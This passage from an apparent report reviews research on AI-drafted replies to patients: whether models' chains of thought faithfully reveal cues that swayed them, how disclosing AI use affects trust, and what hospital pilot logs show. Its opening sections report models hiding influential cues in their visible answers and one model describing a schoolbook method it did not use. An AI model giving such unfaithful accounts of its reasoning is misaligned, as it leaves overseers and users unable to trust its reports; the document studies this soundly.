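Suppose the doctor asks the assistant why it recommended ibuprofen, and it answers that the pain is mild and recent. The reason is sensible, but the assistant may have recommended ibuprofen because the patient's message mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. The explanation doesn't have to list every calculation inside the model.

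Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they usually plant one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer, since there the cue evidently made the difference.
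4. Check whether the model's step-by-step reasoning, known as its chain of thought, acknowledges the cue.

In early experiments, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern, according to Barez and colleagues. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Stanford team), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

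The models Young tested acknowledged the cues more often, at 69.7% on average, though individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%. Part of the improvement comes from Young's cues, which were more explicit than the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on them. The results also depend on the scoring method, since the overall average was 82.6% with a second automated judge.

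A reviewer may also miss an acknowledgment of the cue because many models write their reasoning in a separate text that users may never see. A keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of these reasoning texts but in about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. Part of the gap may arise simply because the prompt asked for one option and not for an account of what had influenced the choice. Either way, a doctor who reads only the finished draft would usually learn nothing about the cue.

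### Cues in emails and notes

Drafting assistants and agents also read material outside the user's request. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a user's preferences in emails, Slack messages, notes and browsing histories. In one scenario, the model had to comment on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees after seeing material that revealed the user's politics. The researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the planted signs.

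All 15 models, including large 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw emails than when a summary stated it.

Similarly, if a complaints officer's notes describe a customer as a nuisance, the assistant might draft a colder reply while its reasoning refers only to the refund policy.

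Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably solve the problem. The gap between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed largely because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. A second AI system that looked for tailored answers did moderately well, scoring 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the reasoning as well raised its score by at most 0.02.

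### How far the tests reach

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that planted cues can make models look less faithful than they are, because a model may use a cue without naming it in words that a judge recognises. Task difficulty also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A current model can easily write a short reply about a sore knee, so any reasoning that comes with the reply may have little to do with what it says.

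*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) supports the same conclusion for closed commercial models. It tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer and found that fewer than 18% were in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed 54% of its steps on school mathematics problems. Training may help. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a new training method led models to name a cue that they would otherwise have followed without mentioning it.

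A reason the model gives when asked afterwards deserves even less trust. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

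### What explanations are still good for

An unfaithful reason can still be worth reading if the doctor treats it as a claim to check. For example, the doctor can check "Ibuprofen is safe with her current medicines" against the medication list, regardless of how the model produced it. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend keeping chains of thought for communication and monitoring. They object to treating them as sufficient evidence of how a system reached its output, as 14 of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample did.

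Explanations also let people contest a message. When a company refuses a customer's claim, she can argue with "you reported the damage after the seven-day deadline" but not with "your claim does not meet our criteria". As with the legal rights to an explanation, this works only if the company gives the rule it actually applied.

Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on professionals who work with AI and found that explanations rarely helped them in practice. Experts often found them frustrating or irrelevant and ignored them. Simkute proposes explanations that build skill and vary with the reader's expertise, the risk and the time available. For example, a trainee could see why a blood thinner rules out ibuprofen, while an experienced doctor with many messages to answer would see only that the two drugs conflict. The proposal is based on literature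 reviews and design workshops, so it still needs testing on real errors.

An ordinary software log is more dependable than the model's own account for tracing an error to its source. If the log shows that the assistant never retrieved the medication list, the provider has a likely cause for the missing warning and can fix it for every patient. If the log shows that the assistant did retrieve the list, that cause is ruled out, but the log can't show whether the list influenced the draft.

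Links to sources have the best support of the forms in the first table. Most people don't click them, so the clinic should show the relevant line of the record beside the statement it supports. A warning that the draft conflicts with the record also looks promising, especially if it includes the name of the medicine and a next step, such as opening the medication list. The case for adding a paragraph of arguments for the draft, or for shading words by probability, is much weaker.

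None of these experiments had doctors check AI replies to patients, so a clinic would have to test whether the features work there. The requirements table for the clinic measured explainability by the share of links that support their statements. That shows whether the links are accurate, but doctors may never look at them. Running the planted-error test with and without the links would show whether the links help doctors catch more errors.

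## Experiments on telling recipients that AI was used

Patients don't see the links or warnings that a clinic might put beside a draft for their doctor. At most, they see a line in the reply that mentions AI. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how patients react to such a line. In late 2023 they sent three surveys to the patient advisory committee of Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 members responded. Each survey contained an invented patient message and a reply. The three messages were about a routine refill, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer.

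Doctors wrote one set of replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which doctors checked for accuracy but changed very little. The researchers told readers that a human had written the reply, that AI had written it, or nothing about its author. They assigned these labels regardless of the real author, which let them separate reactions to the text from reactions to the label.

Readers preferred the AI's text. On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for the reader felt. Telling readers that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by a smaller amount, 0.13 points compared with a notice that a human had written it (0.05 to 0.22) and 0.09 points compared with no notice (0.01 to 0.17). Overall, 78% of readers were satisfied when the notice credited AI, 81% when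 there was no notice, and 82% when it credited a human.

The researchers found no sign that the effect of the notice depended on the real author, so the effects of the notice and the author can be added. On that basis, an AI reply with an AI notice would score about 0.21 points higher than a doctor's own reply with no notice. The seriousness of the message made no detectable difference either, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

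However, patient satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. A patient might rate the ibuprofen draft highly because it is friendly and clear. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients don't show automation bias, since they preferred messages they believed came from a clinician, but a patient can like a reply slightly less and still follow its wrong advice. The respondents were also older, better educated and more often white than the committee members who didn't respond, and they rated messages that were not about their own health.

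In a follow-up survey, 893 of them ranked five possible disclosure statements. The shortest, "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", was the favourite, and 33% put it first. That is a modest lead, since each statement would have come first about 20% of the time if people had no preference. The researchers said their health system was adopting this statement, but they had only asked people to rank the statements and had not measured how it affected satisfaction. The statement names the doctor as the writer and doesn't mention AI, so a patient could easily think that the doctor had used a spell-checker.

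### Whether recipients can tell for themselves

A notice would matter less if patients could recognise AI text unaided. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) showed 392 Americans ten real patient questions, five with a clinician's reply and five with one from ChatGPT. Participants knew about the even split and could earn a bonus for correct answers. They identified about 65% of the replies correctly, ranging from 49% to 86% across the ten questions. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to match the length of the clinician's replies, which removed one clue.

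That was in January 2023, and newer results are mostly closer to guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one, readers of Hungarian narrative texts were right 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a partner that could be a person or a bot. They were right 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them about the bot and 52% if they hadn't, and patients reading a doctor's email usually have no such warning.

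A result that is "not clearly above 50%" may still be better than guessing. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, so a study with few judges could hardly count as clearly above 50%, whatever its score. For example, two people who assess applications to a physiotherapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their study isn't one of the two counted as clearly above 50%. The average accuracy across studies of applications and academic texts was 58%.

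Some readers are much better than others at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues. Training raised untrained readers' accuracy only to about 55%, even with text from GPT-3. Most patients therefore won't recognise an AI-drafted reply, but a few will, and they may tell others.

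### Trust in people who admit using AI

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly measured trust in the sender, and the losses look larger. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

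In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse. Everyone read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half then saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in him averaged 2.38 among those who saw that he had used ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations, but a replication found the same pattern.

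The effect of telling recipients about AI use seems to depend on the type of message. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing* (2024), Coman and Cardon had 887 working adults judge AI-written workplace messages, with or without a statement that AI had written them. The six messages were a correction, a congratulation and an apology, each written once by ChatGPT and once by Google's writing tool. According to the University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails*, readers who were told about the AI found four of the six less sincere and caring.

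The same two researchers then asked 1,158 professionals about an email congratulating a team, and varied how much of it AI had written. Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, reports that 93% regarded a supervisor as the author after light AI editing, compared with 25% when AI had written most of the email and they couldn't see the supervisor's instructions to it. More than 80% found the lightly assisted supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% for heavy assistance, according to HR Dive. Readers minded what heavy assistance implied about the supervisor's effort, though they did not find the emails less effective and most said they were comfortable with them. This concern would probably be greater for a reply to a frightened patient than for a refill confirmation, although Cavalier's experiment found no such difference.

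Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins compared different degrees of AI use in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026). Their 547 participants read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. They learned who had written it only after reading it, and then rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| What readers learned | Trust in JT, work email | Trust in JT, social media post |
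|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote part of it and used AI to refine and present his thoughts | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the email, the first and last rows differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The first two rows differ by about 0.16, which could be due to chance. A doctor who edits a draft is closer to the middle row, so this is good news for clinics that disclose. But the groups were small, so the true loss for the assisted email could still be nearly half a standard deviation, about what Schilke and Reimann found for the dismissal letter.

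Everyone in this experiment also received a statement about authorship, so it can't show how disclosing AI use compares with saying nothing. In Cavalier's study, patients reacted to messages with no such statement much as they did to messages with a human byline, which suggests that the two baselines are similar. Patients may assume that a person wrote a message unless told otherwise.

The trust figures and Cavalier's satisfaction figures measure different things, so they don't show that patients are more forgiving than employees or students. A patient might be satisfied with a reply and still trust her doctor less for using AI to write it, and Cavalier's surveys did not measure whether this happened.

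### Does disclosure punish honest senders?

If admitting AI use reduces trust and recipients can seldom detect it, an honest sender is at a disadvantage to one who stays silent. Schilke and Reimann warn that disclosure could penalise people who comply, even when their work is just as good, and so encourage concealment. Sahebi and colleagues make a similar point about perverse incentives.

Silence carries a risk too. In the Arizona experiments, trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI detector, than when the sender admitted it. If trust is all that counts, silence is the better bet only when:

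*chance of exposure × loss if exposed < loss from admitting it*

Suppose that being found out reduces trust one and a half times as much as admitting to AI use. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. The chance is well below that for an employee who sends a colleague one AI-drafted email. A clinic is more exposed, because its staff know about the tool, its logs record the drafts, and one complaint can reveal the practice to every patient. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of revealing the practice, independently of the others, the total risk would pass two thirds after about 1,100 replies. The health system in the earlier worked example, whose doctors use 200 drafts a day, would reach that point in six working days. On these invented numbers, the argument for silence appears much weaker for organisations than for individuals.

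It is also uncertain whether the penalty discourages people from disclosing. These experiments measured how readers react, but that reaction can only influence a sender's decision to disclose if the sender anticipates it, and many people may not. Sahebi's participants expected a disclosure to leave their opinion of a text roughly unchanged (4.17 on a scale where 4 is neutral), although the experiment showed a clear loss of trust when AI had done all the writing. Cardon and Coman likewise found that people judge their own AI use more leniently than their supervisor's. Senders who think this way would disclose without much worry at first and might stop after a bad reaction.

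One way to protect honest senders is to require everyone to disclose AI use. In an essay on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann present voluntary and mandatory disclosure as two options and note that there is no consensus on which to choose. A mandatory rule removes the advantage of silence only if someone enforces it and it covers the message in question. The EU and California rules generally require no notice on a private reply that a doctor has properly reviewed. A clinic that labels those replies anyway takes on a penalty that other clinics can avoid by not disclosing.

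### Reasons to disclose despite the penalty

Cavalier and colleagues recommend disclosure even though it lowered satisfaction. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including where the advice came from. Patients already depend on clinicians who know more than they do, and hiding the AI's role would increase that imbalance. If this is right, the 0.09-point drop in satisfaction should not affect whether to disclose, though it may affect how.

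Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who supports transparency in principle but doubts that it helps patients much in practice. A bare notice may mean little to them, while a full account of the technology and its risks could overwhelm them. Cavalier and colleagues consider it ethically reasonable for a clinic to let each patient choose how much to hear about AI, but hard to carry out.

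Calling the loss of trust a "penalty" also assumes that the original level was right. A patient who believes her doctor wrote every word may trust the reply more than it deserves, given that doctors in Biro's simulation missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Slightly less trust would then be more accurate, but she might also ignore correct advice. Sahebi's study came closest to testing this by asking participants how likely they were to use the email's information in forming their own opinion. The ratings averaged 5.55 for JT's own email, 5.46 for the AI-assisted one and 4.23 for the one written by AI alone. If patients react similarly, a label on a reviewed draft would barely discourage them from following good advice, while a label on an unreviewed reply would make them noticeably more cautious. However, deciding whether to take a medicine is very different from forming a view on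 remote work.

The penalty may also shrink as AI writing becomes common, if the reaction starts with surprise. Schilke and Reimann found that people who learned of the ChatGPT draft saw the director's way of working as less typical, which was linked to doubts about his commitment and authenticity. Evidence from frequent users is mixed. Those in the Arizona experiments still lost trust, but Coman told the University of Florida that frequent users were more likely to view AI-assisted writing positively. The experiments differ too much in their messages and measures to show a trend over time.

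### What the label says

In the Arizona experiments, trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. This seems to conflict with Sahebi's finding for AI-assisted email, but that result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a moderate loss of trust. The safest reading is that senders can reduce the loss by describing real human involvement but can't count on eliminating it.

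Giving a good reason for using AI may improve how recipients react. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, tested labels on AI-generated news images with 1,171 people. Readers reacted better to labels stating that the newsroom wanted to protect victims' privacy than to labels that mentioned saving costs or gave no reason. By analogy, patients might accept a notice about AI use more readily if it could truthfully add "so that we can answer you the same day".

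*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested the length of AI disclosures in a small experiment on news. Participants read short articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed one. A typical one-line label was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed labels also described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and at the end of each session they decided whether to subscribe to the outlet.

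| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions that ended in a subscription | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label reduced trust little or not at all, while the detailed one reduced trust in lifestyle articles and made people less willing to subscribe. Yet 22 of the 34 participants in the analysis preferred the detailed version, and 11 preferred the short one. Eight of those 11 suggested a short label that readers could click for more information. A clinic could do this with one line above the reply and a link to a page on how its doctors check drafts. That line should include the contact for reporting errors, since readers valued it and many would never follow the link.

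### Whether recipients notice, and whether they check

If labels led readers to check sources more often, that would be an important benefit, because a faulty message would have one more chance of being caught. Prajod's evidence that they do is weak. All participants read the unlabelled articles first and believed they had a limited number of tokens for checking sources, so they may have saved tokens early and spent them later regardless of the labels. Eight said they spent one because they had reached the last article. More participants cited interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking. A token also revealed only the name of the original news organisation and a headline, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have found a mistake.

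A patient is better placed to check a reply, because she knows which medicines she takes. A label that only mentions AI gives her no reason to think of them. A label such as "AI helped draft this reply. Please tell us if it doesn't fit the medicines you take" would at least point her to the missing blood thinner. Researchers could test this wording by giving patients a reply with a deliberate omission and counting how many ask about it with and without the label.

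Any such benefit depends on people reading and remembering the label. Prajod's team placed theirs at the top of the article and told participants to read it first, but 6 of 40 still said they had missed it or not read it in at least one session. In Sahebi's experiment, participants were told who had written the text and were asked moments later who the author was. Only 4% of those told that JT had written it alone answered wrongly, compared with 18% of those told that JT had used AI for help and 22% of those told that AI had written everything. People who expect a human author may overlook or misremember a label that contradicts this. Patients reading on a phone between other tasks would probably do worse.

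Changing where the notice appears might reduce the problem, but neither experiment compared positions. Sahebi's participants learned about the AI after reading, when they had already formed an impression of the text, while Prajod's learned about it before. A notice at the top lets a patient read the whole reply more carefully, and one at the end is easier to miss if she stops reading once she has her answer. A clinic testing its own label should ask readers to say who wrote the reply, because asking only whether they saw a notice would count those who misunderstood it as successes.

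## Records of drafting tools and agents in everyday use

A hospital's log can show that a doctor sent an AI draft unchanged within a minute, but not how well she read it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) warns that light editing can reflect an accurate model or too little scrutiny. Similarly, a user who approves every email an agent proposes within two seconds may have a reliable agent, or may have stopped reading the requests.

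Usage records are still valuable because they cover real patients, ordinary workloads and far more messages than the experiments do. But they can show whether review works only if someone also independently checks what the messages said.

### What the logs measure

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that live trials of AI-drafted replies took place mainly in record software from Epic, an American company. The utilisation rate in that software is based on clicks on a "start with draft" button, so it shows whether a reply began with the draft but not how much of the draft remained in the final reply.

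*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft about elbow pain that suggested considering an x-ray. The doctor kept only the first sentence and told the patient that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury. That reply would count as a used draft in a utilisation rate.

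*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared 919 replies sent at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen with their AI drafts. Clinicians had started 58% of the replies from the draft, but only 43% of those replies shared at least 10% of their words with it. Draft text therefore contributed noticeably to about a quarter of all replies. Some clinicians may have clicked the draft button by mistake and then deleted the text.

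Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn the draft into the sent reply. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) converts it to a score on which 1 means identical, and calls scores from 0.975 to just under 1 "nearly identical".

The most important correction in a message may barely change this score. Changing "you can take ibuprofen" to "you can't take ibuprofen" takes two characters. In a reply of 400 characters, the score would be 1 − 2/400, or 0.995, which indicates almost no editing, even though the correction might prevent serious bleeding. Rewriting the greeting and closing lines would lower the score much more, even if the doctor left a wrong dose in place.

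Time records are also hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines reading time as the interval from opening the patient's message to clicking a reply button, and writing time as the interval from that click to sending the reply. Reading time therefore includes time spent reading the patient's message. If the doctor clicks first and checks the draft afterwards, the checking counts as writing time. The software also can't detect whether she is looking at the screen or talking to a colleague.

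### Hospital pilots in 2023 and 2024

Hospitals in the United States began live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patient messages within months of GPT-4's release in 2023. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 21,000 drafts at nine clinics in Colorado. A later study at New York University covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

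| Pilot | Period | Staff | Utilisation | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar and colleagues, Wisconsin | April to December 2023 | 27 doctors | 17.5% of 7,605 drafts | Not measured |
| Same hospital, follow-up | December 2023 to February 2024 | The doctors and 17 nurses | 35.8% of 2,573 drafts | Not measured |
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | July and August 2023 | 162 clinicians | 20% on average | No significant change |
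| Tai-Seale and colleagues, San Diego | Summer 2023 | 52 doctors with drafts, 70 without | Not reported | Longer reading, no significant change in writing |
| English and colleagues, Colorado | September 2023 to March 2024 | 166 users | 12% of 21,323 drafts | Not measured |
| NYU Tandon, New York | October 2023 to August 2024 | Clinicians and support staff | About 20% | 7% faster with a draft |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen | March to June 2024 | 100 clinicians | 58% of 919 replies | No significant difference |

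The American rates are closer together than they look. Stanford's 20% is an average of each clinician's own rate, so it weights clinicians equally regardless of how many messages they answered. The average clinician there had 59.4 replies with a draft available and used 8.6 of the drafts. This gives a pooled rate of 14.5%, between Colorado's 12% and Wisconsin's original 17.5%.

The staff member's role makes a larger difference. At Stanford, clinical pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while doctors and advanced practice staff in primary care used 15%. In Wisconsin, the rate doubled after nurses joined and the hospital provided more training. English and colleagues suggest that doctors may receive the more complex messages, for which the drafts are less useful.

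This shift towards nurses changes who checks the drafts. In the Colorado survey, nine of 12 nurses said the drafts let them deal with more messages without forwarding them. Eight of the 12 saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 doctors and advanced practice staff. The nurses may have had easier messages, and 12 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. But a hospital that judges its tool by how often staff use it could end up encouraging use among the staff who see the least risk in it.

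Higher use doesn't necessarily mean better drafts, either. In August 2023, the Wisconsin team rewrote its instructions to the model. The share of drafts that doctors marked with a "thumbs down" fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, but the share they used also fell, from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues think doctors may already have decided how useful the drafts were and kept to their habits.

In the Wisconsin study, doctors sent 2.6% of all drafts to patients unchanged or nearly unchanged, but they ignored most of the drafts. Of the 1,327 they used, they sent 202 (about 15%) unchanged or nearly unchanged, and they edited close to half so heavily that the drafts no longer met the study's definition of "similar". In Biro's simulation, 35% to 45% of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. The lower Wisconsin figure doesn't prove that doctors there read more carefully, because they could ignore drafts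 they disliked.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The San Diego pilot gives the best evidence on how drafts affect reading and writing time, because it randomly assigned its 52 volunteers to start receiving drafts immediately or three weeks later. Across 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by an estimated 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

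The increase in reading time was too small to be a clear sign of better oversight. In the group that received drafts first, the median rose from 26 to 31 seconds. The draft about elbow pain has 103 words and takes about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so five extra seconds isn't enough to read a draft of that length in full. Some doctors probably rejected drafts at a glance or had messages without drafts, while others may have read the draft after clicking, when their reading was logged as writing.

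TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at New York University answered about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft. They used drafts only about 20% of the time, so the average gain over all messages is 0.20 × 20, or four seconds. If clinicians also spend five seconds looking at each draft they reject, that adds an average of 0.80 × 5, or four seconds, which cancels the gain. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. Clinicians may also have chosen drafts for the easier messages, which they would have answered faster anyway.

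Staff can value drafts even when the drafts save no time. At Stanford, average mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, though only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys. Not having to start a reply from scratch is a real benefit to a tired doctor, but the lower effort could also mean that she thinks less about the answer. Neither the survey nor the log distinguishes between these explanations.

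Some of these tools also add a line telling patients that a person has reviewed the reply. In San Diego, the software added by default that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. Colorado's drafts contained the words "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by a staff member's name. The software inserts the line when it produces the draft, before anyone has edited it, so the line is false if the doctor sends the draft unchanged. The hospital could have the software add "edited" only after a change, but changing only the greeting would still trigger it.

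### What newer models change

GPT-4 has long been out of date, so these pilots are weak evidence of the quality of current drafts. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on stored messages. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) took 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American hospital system, used about 144,000 to train models, and drew their test messages from the rest.

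Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) presents the research as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and says editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. But the researchers estimated how much a clinician would have to change the drafts. They did not measure time, and the hospital system did not use their models for live messages.

Seegmiller and colleagues split a clinician's own reply into sentences and look for matching content in the AI draft. Sentences missing from the draft count as additions the clinician would have to make, and unmatched draft text counts as deletions. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial set-up used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a list of themes to cover. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the draft text matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combine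 the two figures into a score of 0.26 and conclude that the drafts would save about a quarter of the editing.

One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another, scored 0.24. Clinicians would apparently rewrite a competent colleague's reply almost as much as the AI's. A doctor may therefore have heavily edited a safe draft simply because they preferred different advice or wording.

Small models without special adaptation asked about the patient's medicines in 5% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 30% of their replies. The gap is probably smaller in everyday work, because many of the replies in the comparison came from a few clinicians who were paid to write ideal replies and had the list of themes as a guide. Still, in the ibuprofen case, a draft that answers without asking about medicines gives the patient no prompt to mention her blood thinner.

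*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared draft replies to 51 selected messages. Clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-managed models higher than Epic's and expected to edit them less. The largest improvements were in completeness and empathy, while correctness differed less. If other tools improve in the same way, doctors will send more drafts unchanged, and hospitals will find it even harder to tell from their logs whether doctors checked the facts.

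### Checking a sample of sent replies

By reading the patient's message, the draft, the reply and the patient's record, a second clinician can judge whether the first was right to leave the draft unchanged or missed an error in it. Hospitals may already store most of this material. Chen and colleagues at Stanford extracted 146,681 sets of message, draft and sent reply from records between October 2024 and January 2025.

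Anyone checking a draft reply to a patient has to see the patient's record. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) had two doctors assess 201 GPT-3.5 drafts produced for a medical centre in Ohio. The doctors found only weaknesses in 27.4% of the drafts, only strengths in 26.4%, and both in the rest. They saw only the patient's message and the draft, so they could tell when a draft failed to answer the question, but not when it failed to account for a blood thinner listed in the record.

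Lee and colleagues examined the tool's drafts, not the replies doctors sent, so their figures don't cover the doctors' review. Their reviewers agreed only moderately, at 0.55 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, which is a reason to use two reviewers and resolve their disagreements. In the hospital's trial, two of the six doctors testing the tool withdrew early. The other four all voted against adopting it, partly because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental effort.

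*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which supervising doctors could change the notes and the message to the patient. They edited the treatment plan in 50% to 60% of cases, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in quality after the edits. The doctors couldn't contact the patient directly, which may have limited what they could improve. A hospital that reports a high editing rate as proof of careful oversight would need a similar independent review to show that the edits helped.

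When a doctor disagrees with an AI draft, the doctor can be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that someone adjudicate disagreements between AI and humans, because otherwise an evaluation will count some human errors as AI errors. They cite a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which the AI was correct in nearly half of its disagreements with human staff.

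The sample size depends on what the clinic wants to measure. If reviewers find no serious error in 100 randomly chosen replies, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its replies contain one, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 4.8%. Measuring the miss rate requires a larger sample, because only faulty drafts count toward it. If 5% of drafts are faulty, reviewers must read about 580 to find 29 errors, the number used in the planted-error test. Planting errors is a much faster way to measure the miss rate, but the clinic needs the sample to learn which errors occur and so which ones to plant.

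A clinic with little time could focus its checks on replies that were sent quickly and unedited. It would find more missed errors per hour, but it couldn't assume the same error rate across all its replies.

### A chatbot with no reviewer

Chatbots have no edits to count, so oversight depends on checking their conversations. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a chatbot that explains test results. In July and August 2025, 131 patients in San Diego tried it with their own results in a test version of the hospital's portal. They rated its usability 81 out of 100, and 77% were very or extremely likely to use it again.

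Apart from some initial accuracy checks, nobody logged the answers or systematically reviewed them for errors. The study therefore shows that patients liked the chatbot, but not that its explanations were safe. One patient whose pathology report listed several polyps asked how worried to be. The researchers note that such patients should also hear that a benign polyp can need continued monitoring because of its size. A patient who didn't know this could easily be satisfied with an answer that left it out.

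The chatbot's supplier has since begun testing it on thousands of simulated conversations, which an AI system grades and people periodically audit. This testing can reveal common faults before release. Poursoltan and colleagues consider it especially important to check, after release, whether the chatbot passes a conversation to a clinician when it should. A hospital can't learn this by counting escalations, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the chatbot handled alone and look for patients who needed a clinician.

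### Approvals and logs in sending agents

Agents that send messages can bring back a human reviewer by asking for approval. Mistral's Work agent asks before it sends anything, while users of OpenAI's dots decide what the agent may do without approval. Either company could calculate how often users approve requests, but an approval rate of, for example, 98% would have the same two possible explanations as an unedited draft.

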